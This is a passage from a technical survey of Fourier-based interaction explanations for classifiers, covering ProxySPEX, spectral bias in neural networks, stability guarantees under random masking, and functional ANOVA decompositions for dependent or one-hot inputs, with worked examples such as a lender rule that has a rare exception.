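Forty thousand model runs is a lot for one explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a pattern in the spectra. If a set of words has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In the double negative, for instance, "never" and "fails" each have a coefficient, in addition to the one for the pair.

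To measure this, they took film reviews and captioned images, ran SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, and listed the k largest coefficients. For each set on the list, they removed each member in turn and computed the share of the resulting sets that were also on the list, counting the empty set as 1. If the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the shares are 1, 1, 1 and ½, because {1,3} yields {1}, which is on the list, and {3}, which isn't. The average is 7/8. On the real examples, the average was above 80 per cent for every k they tried.

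Single words inflate that figure a little. A single word's only smaller subset is the empty set, so it scores 1 whenever the constant term is on the list. If half the list consists of single words, an average of 80 per cent means about 60 per cent for the larger sets. This is still far more than we would expect by chance, because a long text contains so many pairs and triples.

Boosted trees are good at finding such hierarchies. The training algorithm selects each split in a tree by how much it immediately reduces the error, so it can find a word that matters on its own and then, further down the same branch, a second word that changes the effect of the first. If only the combination matters, as in XOR, no first split reduces the error, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing one.

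ProxySPEX uses this in the following way:

1. Run the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the model's score from the mask.
3. Compute the spectrum of the trees by the recursion that FourierSHAP uses, and keep the largest coefficients. On the reviews and captions, about 200 were enough to preserve the fit.
4. If cross-validation shows an improvement, fit the coefficients of these sets again, this time to the model's own scores.

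OddSHAP has much the same outline, except that it keeps only sets of odd size because it aims at Shapley values.

On film reviews and captions, ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. Fitting the trees takes time, so total running time fell by less, a factor of about 3 for DistilBERT and 5 for the larger captioning model. Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a sparse regression on single inputs, using between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 per cent more faithful on average, and the gap grew with more masks because LASSO cannot represent interactions between inputs. With this few masks, SPEX caught up with LASSO only at the top of the range. In the removal test, removing the inputs ProxySPEX chose changed the score over 20 per cent more than removing those LASSO chose.

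These comparisons cover 20 reviews and 50 examples from each of the other datasets, and no example had more than 512 inputs. ProxySPEX's budget of 8n log₂ n also grows faster than SPEX's. For 1,000 words it is about 80,000, nearly twice SPEX's, although ProxySPEX may well need only a fraction of that.

As one would expect, ProxySPEX fails on functions that aren't hierarchical. In a simulation, Butler and colleagues built functions from ten random sets of five inputs, with no weight on any smaller set. Boosted trees did much worse on these than on hierarchical functions. SPEX would suit a learned encoder like TurboAE-binary well, but ProxySPEX would suit it badly, because the encoder's second block is a pure parity of four bits.

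### Larger models and other parts to switch off

It is hard to say how far these results apply to larger language models. The word-masking experiments in both papers use models released in 2024 or earlier. The main text of *ProxySPEX* names Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the question-answering tasks, but its appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments, so even the size of the largest model tested is unclear. One obstacle to using larger models is the amount of computation. Explaining one answer with some 43,000 runs on a 1,000-word text requires the model to process 43 million words.

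*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) provides some newer evidence of sparsity. It extracts interactions from several language models for 20 randomly chosen inputs. In every combination of model and dataset, a few interactions were large and the vast majority were close to zero. But sparsity depends on how one defines an interaction. The alarm that sounds only when all ten lights are on has one interaction if interactions are defined as ANDs of inputs, but 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients.

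Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to a model with 8 billion parameters by switching off parts of the network instead of masking words. The inputs were attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, and there were 96 of them from three neighbouring layers. The score was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. After 5,000 runs, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU, they used the surrogate to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models answered more held-out questions correctly than models whose heads were chosen with LASSO. In the deeper layers, more of the weight was on combinations of heads, mostly within the same layer.

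Finding interactions isn't always worth the effort. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for school arithmetic. A regression on single heads used 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX used 500 runs to search 96. Removing the five heads chosen by either method reduced the model's accuracy by about the same amount. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual number of runs, so it might have done better with more. Still, the simpler method may be better for someone who only wants to know which few parts matter most.

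### Does the answer depend on the mask?

The main objection to all this work is that masked texts, such as "Her ___ never ___ to ___", are unlike anything people write. A random mask hides half the words on average, and the model may never have seen such a text in training. The Fourier coefficients are calculated from the model's scores on these texts, so some of them may reflect how the model reacts to gaps rather than how it reads reviews. Swingler's random pixel patterns raised the same problem for digits.

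The choice of mask can also change the result, even when the model and the sentence stay the same. One can replace a word with a marker, delete it, or put a neutral word in its place, and each choice defines a different function v. In the invented example with "never" and "fails", if another mask raised the score with both words masked from 0 to 2, all four coefficients would change by ½. The pair's coefficient would rise from 3/2 to 2, the coefficient on "fails" would fall from ½ to 0, and the Shapley value of "fails" would fall from 1 to 0.

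Two results on DistilBERT suggest that such choices may matter in practice. In the shortest film reviews that Kang and colleagues tested, sets of up to four words explained nearly all the variance. Fumagalli and colleagues found substantial weight on sets of more than five inputs when the same type of model rated 14-token excerpts. The two groups may have used different texts, scores and masks, any of which could explain the difference. If large sets matter, SPEX with t = 5 would miss most of them.

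Neither SPEX paper answers the objection directly. Both treat masking as established practice, and the limitations they discuss are the assumption of sparsity or hierarchy, the cost, and the difficulty of reading long lists of interactions. Kang and colleagues warn users against over-interpreting the results. The best evidence against the objection comes from natural texts. Swapping four words for synonyms and deleting the sentence about stretching both produced ordinary English, and the answers changed in the direction that SPEX had indicated. The agreement with human labels in HotpotQA also suggests that masking measures more than the model's reaction to gaps in the text. But the synonym and deletion tests together cover one prompt and two models.

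One could also mask only a few words at a time, to stay closer to the original text. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a local version of Harmonica, which was more accurate for texts with few masked words but had a high error for the others. Parity functions become correlated over such a sample, so the regression weights are not the Fourier coefficients of v, and Parseval's identity no longer splits the error into two sums.

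Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose five tiers of evidence for judging explanation methods and say that SPEX struggles to meet some of them. The criticism carries some weight because Yu co-wrote both SPEX papers. One tier requires explanations to stay stable under reasonable perturbations, and replacing one meaningless marker with another seems about as reasonable as any. Neither SPEX paper reports running the same reviews with two different masks and comparing the largest coefficients, though this would only double the computation.

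## Classifiers that depend on many inputs at once or on rare combinations

SPEX and ProxySPEX work well when most of a classifier's Fourier weight lies on small sets of inputs, and flipping inputs one at a time works well when every relevant input changes the output fairly often. A classifier can meet either condition while badly violating the other.

### A parity of 20 inputs

Like XOR, the function f(x) = x₁x₂…x₂₀ has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, on the set of all its inputs, and every input has influence 1. A tester can therefore prove that all 20 inputs are relevant with 21 runs, one on a random x and one more with each input flipped in turn.

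A fit limited to sets of at most five inputs can use 21,700 parity functions, but f has a coefficient of zero on all of them, so the best fit is the constant 0, with an R² of 0. Raising the limit to 19 doesn't change this. SPEX would find nothing if limited to sets of up to five, and ProxySPEX would fail for the same reason as on XOR. The Goldreich–Levin search succeeds easily because one group holds all the weight in every round.

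An analyst who uses the wrong method here can tell that the fit is worthless because its R² on fresh inputs is near 0.

### A rule with one rare exception

Now suppose a lender approves applicants who have a job (x₁) and rejects those who don't, but also approves anyone whose other 20 yes/no answers match one particular pattern. Flipping x₂ can change the decision only if the other 19 answers in the pattern already match, which has probability 2⁻¹⁹. The applicant must also have no job, since the lender approves everyone else anyway. That halves the probability, so

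Inf₂(f) = 2⁻¹⁹ · ½ = 2⁻²⁰,

or about one in a million, and the same goes for the other 19 inputs in the pattern. If the pattern is all yeses, the expansion comes from

f(x) = x₁ + (1 − x₁) · (1 + x₂)/2 · … · (1 + x₂₁)/2.

The coefficient on {x₁} is 1 − 2⁻²⁰, and each of the other 2,097,151 sets has a coefficient of size 2⁻²⁰. Half of all the sets, or 2²⁰, contain x₂. Each of their coefficients has a square of 2⁻⁴⁰, so the squares again add up to 2⁻²⁰.

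| | Parity of 20 inputs | Job rule with exception |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 20 | 21 |
| Influence of each of the 20 inputs | 1 | 0.00000095 |
| Total influence | 20 | 1.00002 |
| Best R² with sets of up to five | 0 | 0.999998 |
| Chance that 10,000 random flips of one of the 20 change the answer at least once | 100% | 1% |

The last figure is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^10,000. A tester who flips each of the 20 inputs in turn for all 10,000 random applicants needs 210,000 runs and still has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no change. The tester needs about 3.1 million pairs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a change for a given input. After 10,000 pairs without a change, the tester should report that the input's influence is probably below 0.0003, not that the classifier doesn't depend on it.

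Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help either. Each application without a job tests one of the 2²⁰ possible patterns, and a rejection rules out only that one. If all patterns are equally likely, finding the right one takes about half a million queries on average, or about half a trillion for a pattern of 40 answers. R² doesn't reveal the problem this time, because it is almost perfect for a surrogate that uses x₁ alone.

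### What weights and real data can add

Someone who can see inside the model has better options. In a decision tree, the exception is a readable path, and comparing pairs of leaves gives the influence exactly. In a neural network, the exception might appear as a neuron with equal weights on 20 inputs and a threshold just below the sum of those weights, although training can spread the same rule over many neurons. Verification software can also check whether the network ever approves an applicant without a job. This check is NP-hard in general, but a particular network may be easy to check, as VeriSHAP's digit network was.

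Real applications help if the pattern is rare only among random ones. Twenty answers such as "no bankruptcy" and "no missed payments" often occur together. If 1 per cent of real applicants match the pattern and half of those have no job, about 50 of every 10,000 real applications come from people the lender approves without a job. But if the pattern is a secret password, real applications won't contain it. The training data might contain it if someone planted the exception by adding examples.

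### Evidence that networks favour small sets

Both examples are artificial, so how often do trained models look like them? *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) gave an early theoretical answer for parities. It studied fully connected networks with random weights, in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The outputs then follow a joint normal distribution, so the covariance K(x, y) between the outputs on any two inputs x and y describes the random network.

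For ±1 inputs, K depends only on how many positions of x and y agree. Multiply K(x, y) by χ_S(y), average over y, and substitute y = xz, where xz is the position-by-position product. The result is χ_S(x) times an average over z that depends only on the size of S. The parity functions are therefore the eigenfunctions of K. In other words, the network's Fourier coefficients are independent random numbers with mean zero, and their variance μₖ depends only on the size k of the set. Yang and Salman prove that

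μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The same holds for the kernel that describes training in this limit, where a larger value means faster learning. Very wide networks should therefore learn smaller sets before larger ones, at least when both sizes are even or both are odd.

This preference is weak because it compares single coefficients, and there are far more large sets than small ones. If all the variances were equal, the inequalities would still hold, but a network with 20 inputs would have on average only 2 per cent of its Fourier weight on sets of up to five inputs. Yang and Salman show that deep networks with large weights and S-shaped units can come arbitrarily close to this extreme, where the random function looks like white noise. But in networks with ReLU units a single term dominates, so a typical random network is close to a very simple function. They conclude that the bias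 towards simple functions is not universal. Teney (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, similarly concludes that the architecture sets a preferred level of complexity, which is low with ReLU units but need not be low in general.

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause tested the preference in finite networks in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias* (2023). They built target functions of ten inputs. Each function was a sum of five parities with equal coefficients, on sets of one to five inputs. They trained a network of about 12,000 parameters on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs and computed its exact spectrum after every pass through the data. They did this for every combination of five targets, five training samples and five random seeds, which gave 125 runs.

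The networks learned the small sets early and never properly learned the large ones. They also acquired coefficients on small sets that the target function didn't have. Larger training sets, up to 400 examples, put more weight on large sets, but the networks still didn't learn them properly. The same network did learn the large sets when Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which favours sparse spectra. The network could therefore represent the target, but ordinary training didn't find it. With 824 of the answers missing, many functions fit the examples, and ordinary training favoured those with more weight on small sets.

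That choice can be wrong for real data. For the 13-input protein dataset that FourierSHAP later used, Gorji and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 1 per cent of the coefficients, about 80, describe the measured brightness with an R² of 0.96, and that several of them belong to large sets. They also fitted random forests to this dataset and to the GPU one, and removed coefficients either from the smallest up or from the largest sets down. Their conclusion is that keeping large coefficients matters more than keeping small sets. (The supplement reports more harm from removing the smallest coefficients, which contradicts this. It probably swaps the two, since by Parseval's identity removing the smallest ones does the least damage on uniform inputs.)

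### Transformers trained on noisy bits

In the most recent experiments, reported in *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on random bits, some of which they flipped with probability p after computing the correct label. They then tested the transformers on clean bits to see whether the models had learned the original rule. For comparison they used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time.

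The median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at learning majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did, though many runs failed completely. According to Peters and colleagues, this parity task is near the limit of what small transformers can learn even without noise, so such a network is unlikely to learn a parity of 20 bits from examples.

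Then they tried 3,200 random functions that depend on at least five of ten bits. The transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually failed on clean data. The Fourier expansion helps to explain this. Flipping each bit with probability p multiplies the coefficient on S by (1 − 2p)^|S|, as in the robustness formula for audits, so the best prediction from noisy bits is the sign of

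Σ_S (1 − 2p)^|S| f̂(S) χ_S(x).

Parity remains the best rule under noise because it has only one Fourier term, and shrinking that term doesn't change its sign. A majority of an odd number of bits also remains the best rule. For most other functions, terms on small sets of inputs shrink less than terms on large sets, which changes the sign of the sum on some inputs. With 20 per cent noise, each bit has an influence of about 0.34 on the best predictor for a random function of many bits, compared with ½ on the function itself.

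This failure alone doesn't prove a preference for simple functions, since any learner that minimises errors on noisy data should drop the original rule. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a function where the original rule makes only slightly more errors on noisy data than a simpler one. Their function depends on eight of 14 bits and is 1 when exactly three or four of those eight are 1. At 20 per cent noise, this rule is wrong 38.0 per cent of the time. A rule that also outputs 1 when exactly two of the eight are 1 is wrong 37.6 per cent of the time, and its total influence is 2.6 instead of 3.5.

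The transformers moved towards the simpler rule. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours high total influence, the transformers could learn the original rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The LSTMs also failed to learn the original rule, but because they memorised the training data. This is better evidence of a real preference than the 3,200 failures, but it comes from one function and 19 runs per setup. On a majority of four bits among 30, where the noisy optimum was much more accurate than the true rule, the extra term made little difference.

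### How far the evidence reaches

These results cover infinitely wide fully connected networks, finite ones with ten inputs, and transformers with one to six layers and typically about 30,000 parameters. Gorji and colleagues also trained larger networks, with up to 100 inputs on synthetic data and 236 on a protein dataset, but measured only their prediction error, because computing the exact spectrum is intractable beyond about 20 inputs. Apart from a few real datasets, the training data consisted of uniformly random bits. The Llama models in the word-masking experiments have about 100,000 times as many parameters as these transformers and were trained on human text, so their spectra could easily be different.

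Some evidence also counts against a general rule. TurboAE's second block learned an exact parity of four bits because parity suited the task, and Fumagalli and colleagues found substantial weight on sets of more than five features in DistilBERT and an image classifier. Peters and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to natural language.

Even a network strongly biased towards low-degree functions could learn a rule with a rare exception, given enough examples of the exception. The job rule has 99.9998 per cent of its weight on a single input, and its total influence is almost the same as that of a rule without an exception.

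### Averaging over random masks

One way to handle large sets of inputs is to change the classifier so that it depends less on them. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) studies a smoothed classifier that keeps each feature with probability λ, masks the others, and averages the original model's scores over all such masks.

In the invented double negative from the previous section, the score is the sum of two terms, 6 if "never" and "fails" are both present and −2 if "fails" is present. Smoothing multiplies each term by the probability that all its words are kept. With λ = ½, the 6 becomes 1.5 and the −2 becomes −1, so the full sentence's score falls from 4 to 0.5. Even at λ = 0.9, a term that needs 20 words at once shrinks to 12 per cent of its size.

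The effect on Fourier coefficients is less tidy. With +1 for a kept feature and −1 for a masked one, the average of xᵢ after random masking is λxᵢ − (1 − λ). At λ = ½, the parity x₁x₂ therefore becomes

¼(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = ¼(x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The pair's coefficient drops from 1 to ¼, and each single feature's coefficient changes from 0 to −¼. An analyst who explains the smoothed model would report single-feature effects that are absent from the original. Random flipping, the usual kind of noise in Fourier analysis, doesn't create such effects because it only shrinks each coefficient.

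### Guarantees that an explanation is stable

Smoothing is useful because it makes explanations more stable. Many attribution methods produce a short list of important features, and ideally the model's prediction would stay the same when a few more are included. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an image classifier recognises a sea turtle in a photograph from only the patches chosen by LIME, but adding three more patches changes its prediction to "coral reef".

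An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the predicted class. An older method, by Xue and two colleagues, guarantees this for smoothed classifiers. Each added feature survives the masks with probability λ, so it can change any class probability by at most λ, and it can narrow the gap between the top two classes by at most 2λ. The class is therefore safe for up to

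(gap between the top two classes) / 2λ

added features. The gap can't exceed 1, so λ = ¼ guarantees at most two features. A smaller λ allows more, but accuracy suffers because the model sees so little of each input.

Jin and colleagues propose a softer measure, the stability rate, which is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the class unchanged. It needs no smoothing. The sampling bound for influences also applies to it, so 150 random additions are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, for any model and any number of features. But larger additions vastly outnumber smaller ones. When 49 of an image's 196 patches are selected and r is 100, nearly all the possible additions contain between 60 and 90 patches, so the rate is a poor guide to the effect of adding only a few.

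They tested this on three image classifiers with 2,000 images, and on RoBERTa with 10,653 tweets, selecting the top quarter of the features. For images, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than a random selection. For tweets, the methods were hard to distinguish. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least ½, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The gain was largest for the two ResNets, which are convolutional networks.

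Their theory only partly supports this. They prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate, but the proof assumes that smoothing doesn't change the distance to the decision boundary. Smoothing can reduce that distance, as it did for the double negative, where the score fell from 4 to 0.5.

The sampling method can also miss rare combinations, the weakness illustrated by the job rule. Jin and colleagues use it to certify hard stability when no sampled addition changes the class. But 150 samples without a change give only 90 per cent confidence that at most 1.5 per cent of additions change the class, and a rare combination could easily fall within that share. The older guarantee covers every combination, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

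This difference could change the outcome of the lender's audit. Suppose someone smooths the job rule by flipping each answer with probability 0.1 and averaging the outputs. For a jobless applicant who matches the secret pattern, all 20 answers stay unchanged only 12 per cent of the time. The average output is −0.58, a rejection, so the smoothed rule no longer contains the exception. If the lender makes decisions with the smoothed rule, which takes many model runs per application, the applicant is rejected and the explanation describes the model in use. If the lender keeps using the original rule, the applicant still gets the loan, and an audit of the smoothed rule would not reveal the exception.

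## Inputs that are not independent: one-hot features and other distributions

Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant owns a home, rents, or lives with family. Software often stores such an answer as three bits, of which exactly one is on, a format called one-hot coding. A classifier that approves homeowners could check that bit 1 is on, or it could check that bits 2 and 3 are both off. The two rules give every applicant the same answer. With +1 for a bit that is on, though, "bit 1 on" is f(x) = x₁, while "bits 2 and 3 off" is

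f(x) = −½ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ + ½x₂x₃.

Over uniformly random bits, the influences are (1, 0, 0) for "bit 1 on" and (0, ½, ½) for "bits 2 and 3 off". An analyst would conclude that the two rules depend on entirely different inputs.

| Bits | Can it occur? | "Bit 1 on" | "Bits 2 and 3 off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (owns) | yes | approve | approve |
| 010 (rents) | yes | reject | reject |
| 001 (family) | yes | reject | reject |
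| 000 | no | reject | approve |
| 110 | no | approve | reject |
| 101 | no | approve | reject |
| 111 | no | approve | reject |
| 011 | no | reject | reject |

Five of the eight patterns never occur, and the rules disagree on four of those five. Flipping one bit of a possible pattern always produces an impossible one, so every comparison behind these influences involves an input that never occurs. Starting only from real applicants doesn't help, because the flipped copy is still impossible. If the three answers are equally common, the influences for the two rules become (1, 0, 0) and (0, ⅔, ⅔).

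Longer codes make this much worse. In the GB1 protein data, 80 bits encode four positions with 20 possible amino acids each, so only 160,000 of the about 10²⁴ bit patterns represent possible proteins. Gorji and colleagues checked FourierSHAP's GB1 spectrum on random inputs, practically none of which can have been possible proteins.

### Biased but independent inputs

The mildest repair gives each input its own frequency but keeps the inputs independent. Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011), in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks*, use it to study how genes switch each other on and off. They subtract each input's mean μᵢ, divide by its standard deviation σᵢ, and multiply:

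φ_S(x) = the product of (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ over all i in S.

These functions are orthonormal, which means that the average product of two different ones is 0 and the average square of each is 1. Parseval's identity therefore still holds. Influence needs a correction, because flipping xᵢ changes its rescaled version by 2/σᵢ instead of 2:

Infᵢ(f) = (1/σᵢ²) · the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i.

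If 90 per cent of the majority-of-three lender's applicants meet each condition, then μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. Substituting xᵢ = 0.8 + 0.6φᵢ into the old polynomial gives coefficients of 0.944 for the constant, 0.108 for each single input, −0.144 for each pair and −0.108 for the triple. Each influence falls from ½ to 0.18, the chance that an applicant meets exactly one of the other two conditions. The pair coefficients were 0 under the uniform distribution, but are now larger in magnitude than those of the single inputs. A change in the distribution can therefore add interactions to the spectrum even when the rule stays the same.

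Heckel and colleagues consider independence reasonable for networks shaped like trees but not for those with feedback loops. It isn't reasonable for one-hot bits either, since exactly one of them must be on. If three such bits are each on a third of the time, independently of one another, five ninths of the inputs are still impossible patterns.

### Features with more than two values

One can also undo the one-hot coding and treat housing as a single feature with three values. Morales gives a feature with m values m orthonormal functions, namely the constant 1 and m − 1 others that average zero. Multiplying one function from each feature gives a basis for the whole model. If the three housing answers are equally common, one can choose

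ψ₁ = (√2, −1/√2, −1/√2) and ψ₂ = (0, √(3/2), −√(3/2)),

where the entries are the values for owning, renting and living with family. Both rules then have the same expansion, −⅓ + (2√2/3)ψ₁, since no impossible patterns remain to tell them apart.

O'Donnell's textbook already contains such bases. Morales adds a formula for SHAP values, which generalises the one for uniform yes/no inputs:

SHAP value of i = the sum of ĥ(k) Ψ_k(x*) / d(k) over all terms k that involve feature i.

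Here Ψ_k is one of the products, ĥ(k) is its coefficient in the model h, x* is the input being explained, and d(k) is the number of features in that product. For a homeowner, the value for housing is 1 − (−⅓) = 4/3.

Morales also bounds the error from dropping some of the terms. The SHAP value of feature i changes by at most

√(sum of (Ψ_k(x*)/d(k))² over dropped terms with i) · √(sum of all dropped ĥ(k)²).

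This bound is often too loose to use. With 20 uniform yes/no inputs, dropping every set of three or more inputs makes the first factor about 75. If those sets hold 1 per cent of a ±1-valued classifier's weight, the second factor is 0.1 and the bound is 7.5, although no SHAP value of such a classifier can exceed 2. The bound is more useful when few of the dropped coefficients are non-zero. If only 100 non-zero dropped coefficients involve the input, all on sets of three, the first factor falls to 10/3 and the bound to 0.33. The bound is also looser for people with rare values, because these make Ψ_k(x*) larger. A yes/no answer that one applicant in a hundred gives contributes a factor of almost 10.

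### An orthonormal basis for correlated inputs

Morales still assumes that different features are independent, but they may not be. Homeowners, for example, tend to be older and richer than tenants. An earlier MIT thesis, Xuhong Zhang's *Intelligible Models for Learning Categorical Data via Generalized Fourier Spectrum* (2019), dropped that assumption. Zhang wanted to build readable linear models from combinations of inputs, and considered the uniform distribution the main obstacle to using Fourier methods on real data.

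Zhang puts the inputs in some order and multiplies each one by a factor that depends on how surprising its value is, given the inputs before it:

φᵢ(x) = xᵢ · √(P(the opposite value | earlier inputs) / P(xᵢ | earlier inputs)).

The function for a set of inputs is the product of the functions for its members. If every combination of inputs can occur, these products are orthonormal, so each coefficient is still a simple average and Parseval's identity still holds.

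The order matters, however. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each yes half the time and agree 90 per cent of the time, and a model simply copies x₂. If x₁ comes first, φ₁ is x₁, while φ₂ is x₂/3 when the inputs agree and 3x₂ when they don't. The expansion is

f(x) = 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂,

so 64 per cent of the weight lies on x₁, which the model ignores. If x₂ comes first, all the weight lies on x₂.

Zhang proves that some such defect is unavoidable when the inputs are dependent, because no basis can then simultaneously be orthonormal, use products of single-input functions, and make each set's function depend only on the inputs in that set. The analyst must also estimate the conditional probabilities. A simple model of these probabilities biases the coefficients, while a complex one makes the coefficients noisy. The construction fails entirely for one-hot bits because the first two bits determine the third,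 which makes φ₃ equal to 0 on every possible input.

### The Hoeffding decomposition

In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) instead keep each function dependent only on its own inputs and give up part of the orthogonality.

The Hoeffding decomposition, also called functional ANOVA, writes a model as a sum of terms f_S, one for each set S of inputs. Each f_S depends only on the inputs in S, and its average product with any function of only some of those inputs is zero. This condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, ensures that the term for a pair contains nothing that functions of either input alone could express.

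For yes/no inputs, Ferrere and colleagues show that one explicit function per set is enough:

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · p_S(x)),

where p_S(x) is the probability that the inputs in S have the values they have in x. Under the uniform distribution this probability is 2^−|S|, and ψ_S is the ordinary parity function. To check the orthogonality, multiply ψ_S by any function of a smaller set T inside S and take the average. Weighting by p_S cancels the denominator, which leaves a plain sum over all settings of S. Flipping an input that is in S but not in T reverses the sign of χ_S and changes nothing else, so the sum is zero.

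The argument doesn't work for two sets that only partly overlap or are disjoint. In the example with 90 per cent agreement, ψ₁ is x₁ and ψ₂ is x₂, and their average product is 0.8, so Parseval's identity fails. The score x₁ + x₂ has two coefficients of 1, whose squares sum to 2, but the average of the squared score is 3.6. One can no longer read squared coefficients as shares of the weight or add them up to get influences.

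The expansion of the model that copies x₂ is just ψ₂, regardless of the order in which the inputs are listed. Ferrere and colleagues prove that an input the model doesn't use always gets zero coefficients if every combination of inputs has nonzero probability.

Because the functions are correlated, one has to solve for all the coefficients together. Ferrere and colleagues choose them by least squares, minimising the average of (f(x) − Σ_S β_S ψ_S(x))² over the data. The solution satisfies one linear equation for each set T:

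Σ_S (average of ψ_T ψ_S) · β_S = average of f · ψ_T.

For uniform inputs, every average on the left is 0 except the one with S = T, so each equation gives one coefficient directly. In general, the 2ⁿ equations must be solved together for 2ⁿ unknowns. Ferrere and colleagues therefore keep only the functions of single inputs, or of single inputs and pairs. With pairs included, this leaves 3,241 functions for the 80 bits of GB1. They also add an Elastic Net penalty on the absolute values and squares of the coefficients.

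Leaving larger sets out of the fit can change the coefficients of the smaller sets, which doesn't happen with ordinary Fourier coefficients. For example, the function for inputs 2, 3 and 4 can be correlated with the function for input 1. If the model has a term for inputs 2, 3 and 4 and the fit leaves it out, the fit may assign part of that term to input 1.

### Impossible combinations

One-hot features violate the condition that every combination can occur. With three equally common answers, each ψᵢ is 3/2 when its bit is on and −¾ when it is off. Exactly one bit is on, so

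ψ₁ + ψ₂ + ψ₃ = 3/2 − ¾ − ¾ = 0

for every applicant. The rule that approves homeowners is therefore −⅓ + (8/9)ψ₁, but it is equally −⅓ − (8/9)(ψ₂ + ψ₃), or any mixture of the two. The original ambiguity is back, although the method now uses only possible inputs. The proof of orthogonality fails as well. The function for bits 2 and 3 together averages −¼ over the applicants, when it should average 0.

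The coefficients then depend on the penalty. A penalty on absolute values alone gives bit 1 a coefficient of 8/9 and the other two bits zero. A penalty on squares alone gives bit 1 a coefficient of 16/27 and the other two −8/27 each. With the equal mix that Ferrere and colleagues use, and a small overall penalty, only bit 1 has a nonzero coefficient. If the lender's output ran from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the same penalty would give all three bits nonzero coefficients. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that there is no canonical way to choose among the possible decompositions in this situation, which they consider the most common in practice.

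In a follow-up paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) stop using one-hot bits, which they say create fictitious interactions. A feature with m values gets m − 1 functions, again divided by the probability of the observed values, and different features may depend on each other in any way. The housing feature then has a single term, which is the same for both rules. But values of separate features can also exclude each other, as with age and retirement status, and the decomposition is then no longer unique. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues treat this as a minor problem because their method favours the simplest decomposition and small sets usually reproduce the model well, but that is a weaker defence when the goal is to find which of two features the classifier depends on.

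Exact computation is feasible for up to roughly 10,000 combinations of values. Beyond that, Ferrere and colleagues use only the rows that occur in the data. They tested this on a network trained on black-and-white MNIST digits, the data that Swingler probed with random static. In one image of an 8, the pixels on the left that close the loops lowered the score for "3", and pixels on the right raised it. This looks sensible, but a single image is weak evidence. For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) constructs a similar basis but requires that the probability density never get close to zero, so it again excludes data in which some combinations are impossible.

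### Comparisons with SHAP and TreeHFD

Ferrere and colleagues (2025) tested the yes/no version on six datasets, five of which needed one-hot coding. They computed R² on each dataset itself, not on random inputs. The two classification tasks, on chess endgames and mushrooms, did not involve a neural network.

| Dataset | Bits | Largest sets | R², trees | R², network | Time, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
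| Entacmaea | 13 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 s |
| Chess endgames | 35 | 1 | 0.90 | – | 0.02 s |
| SGEMM | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 35 s |
| GB1 | 80 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 118 s |
| Mushrooms | 116 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 0.18 s |
| avGFP | 233 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 s |

Small sets are enough for some models but not for the GB1 model, where the fit leaves a third of the variance unexplained. The 0.97 for avGFP is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tree model predicted the protein's brightness with a score of only 0.59, and Ferrere and colleagues suspect that it had learned little beyond single-input effects.

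They then divided each term equally among its inputs, as Shapley values do, and compared the results with SHAP. For the tree models, the ten most important features had nearly the same ranking and importance as under TreeSHAP on all six datasets. For the networks, they compared attributions for individual predictions with those from KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, and found close agreement. But they plotted only one prediction per network, plus twelve more on Entacmaea, and gave no numerical measure of agreement.

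TreeHFD (Bénard, 2025) estimates the same decomposition for tree ensembles, but only for shallow trees. Ferrere and colleagues compared their method with it only on Entacmaea and found similar importances. That dataset contains each of its 2¹³ combinations exactly once, so its distribution is uniform and the new functions are the same as the old parities. The comparison therefore does not test whether the two methods agree on dependent inputs. Their method's agreement with TreeSHAP on the other five datasets is more informative, but it also suggests that an analyst who only wanted the top ten features could have used TreeSHAP.

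### True to the model or true to the data

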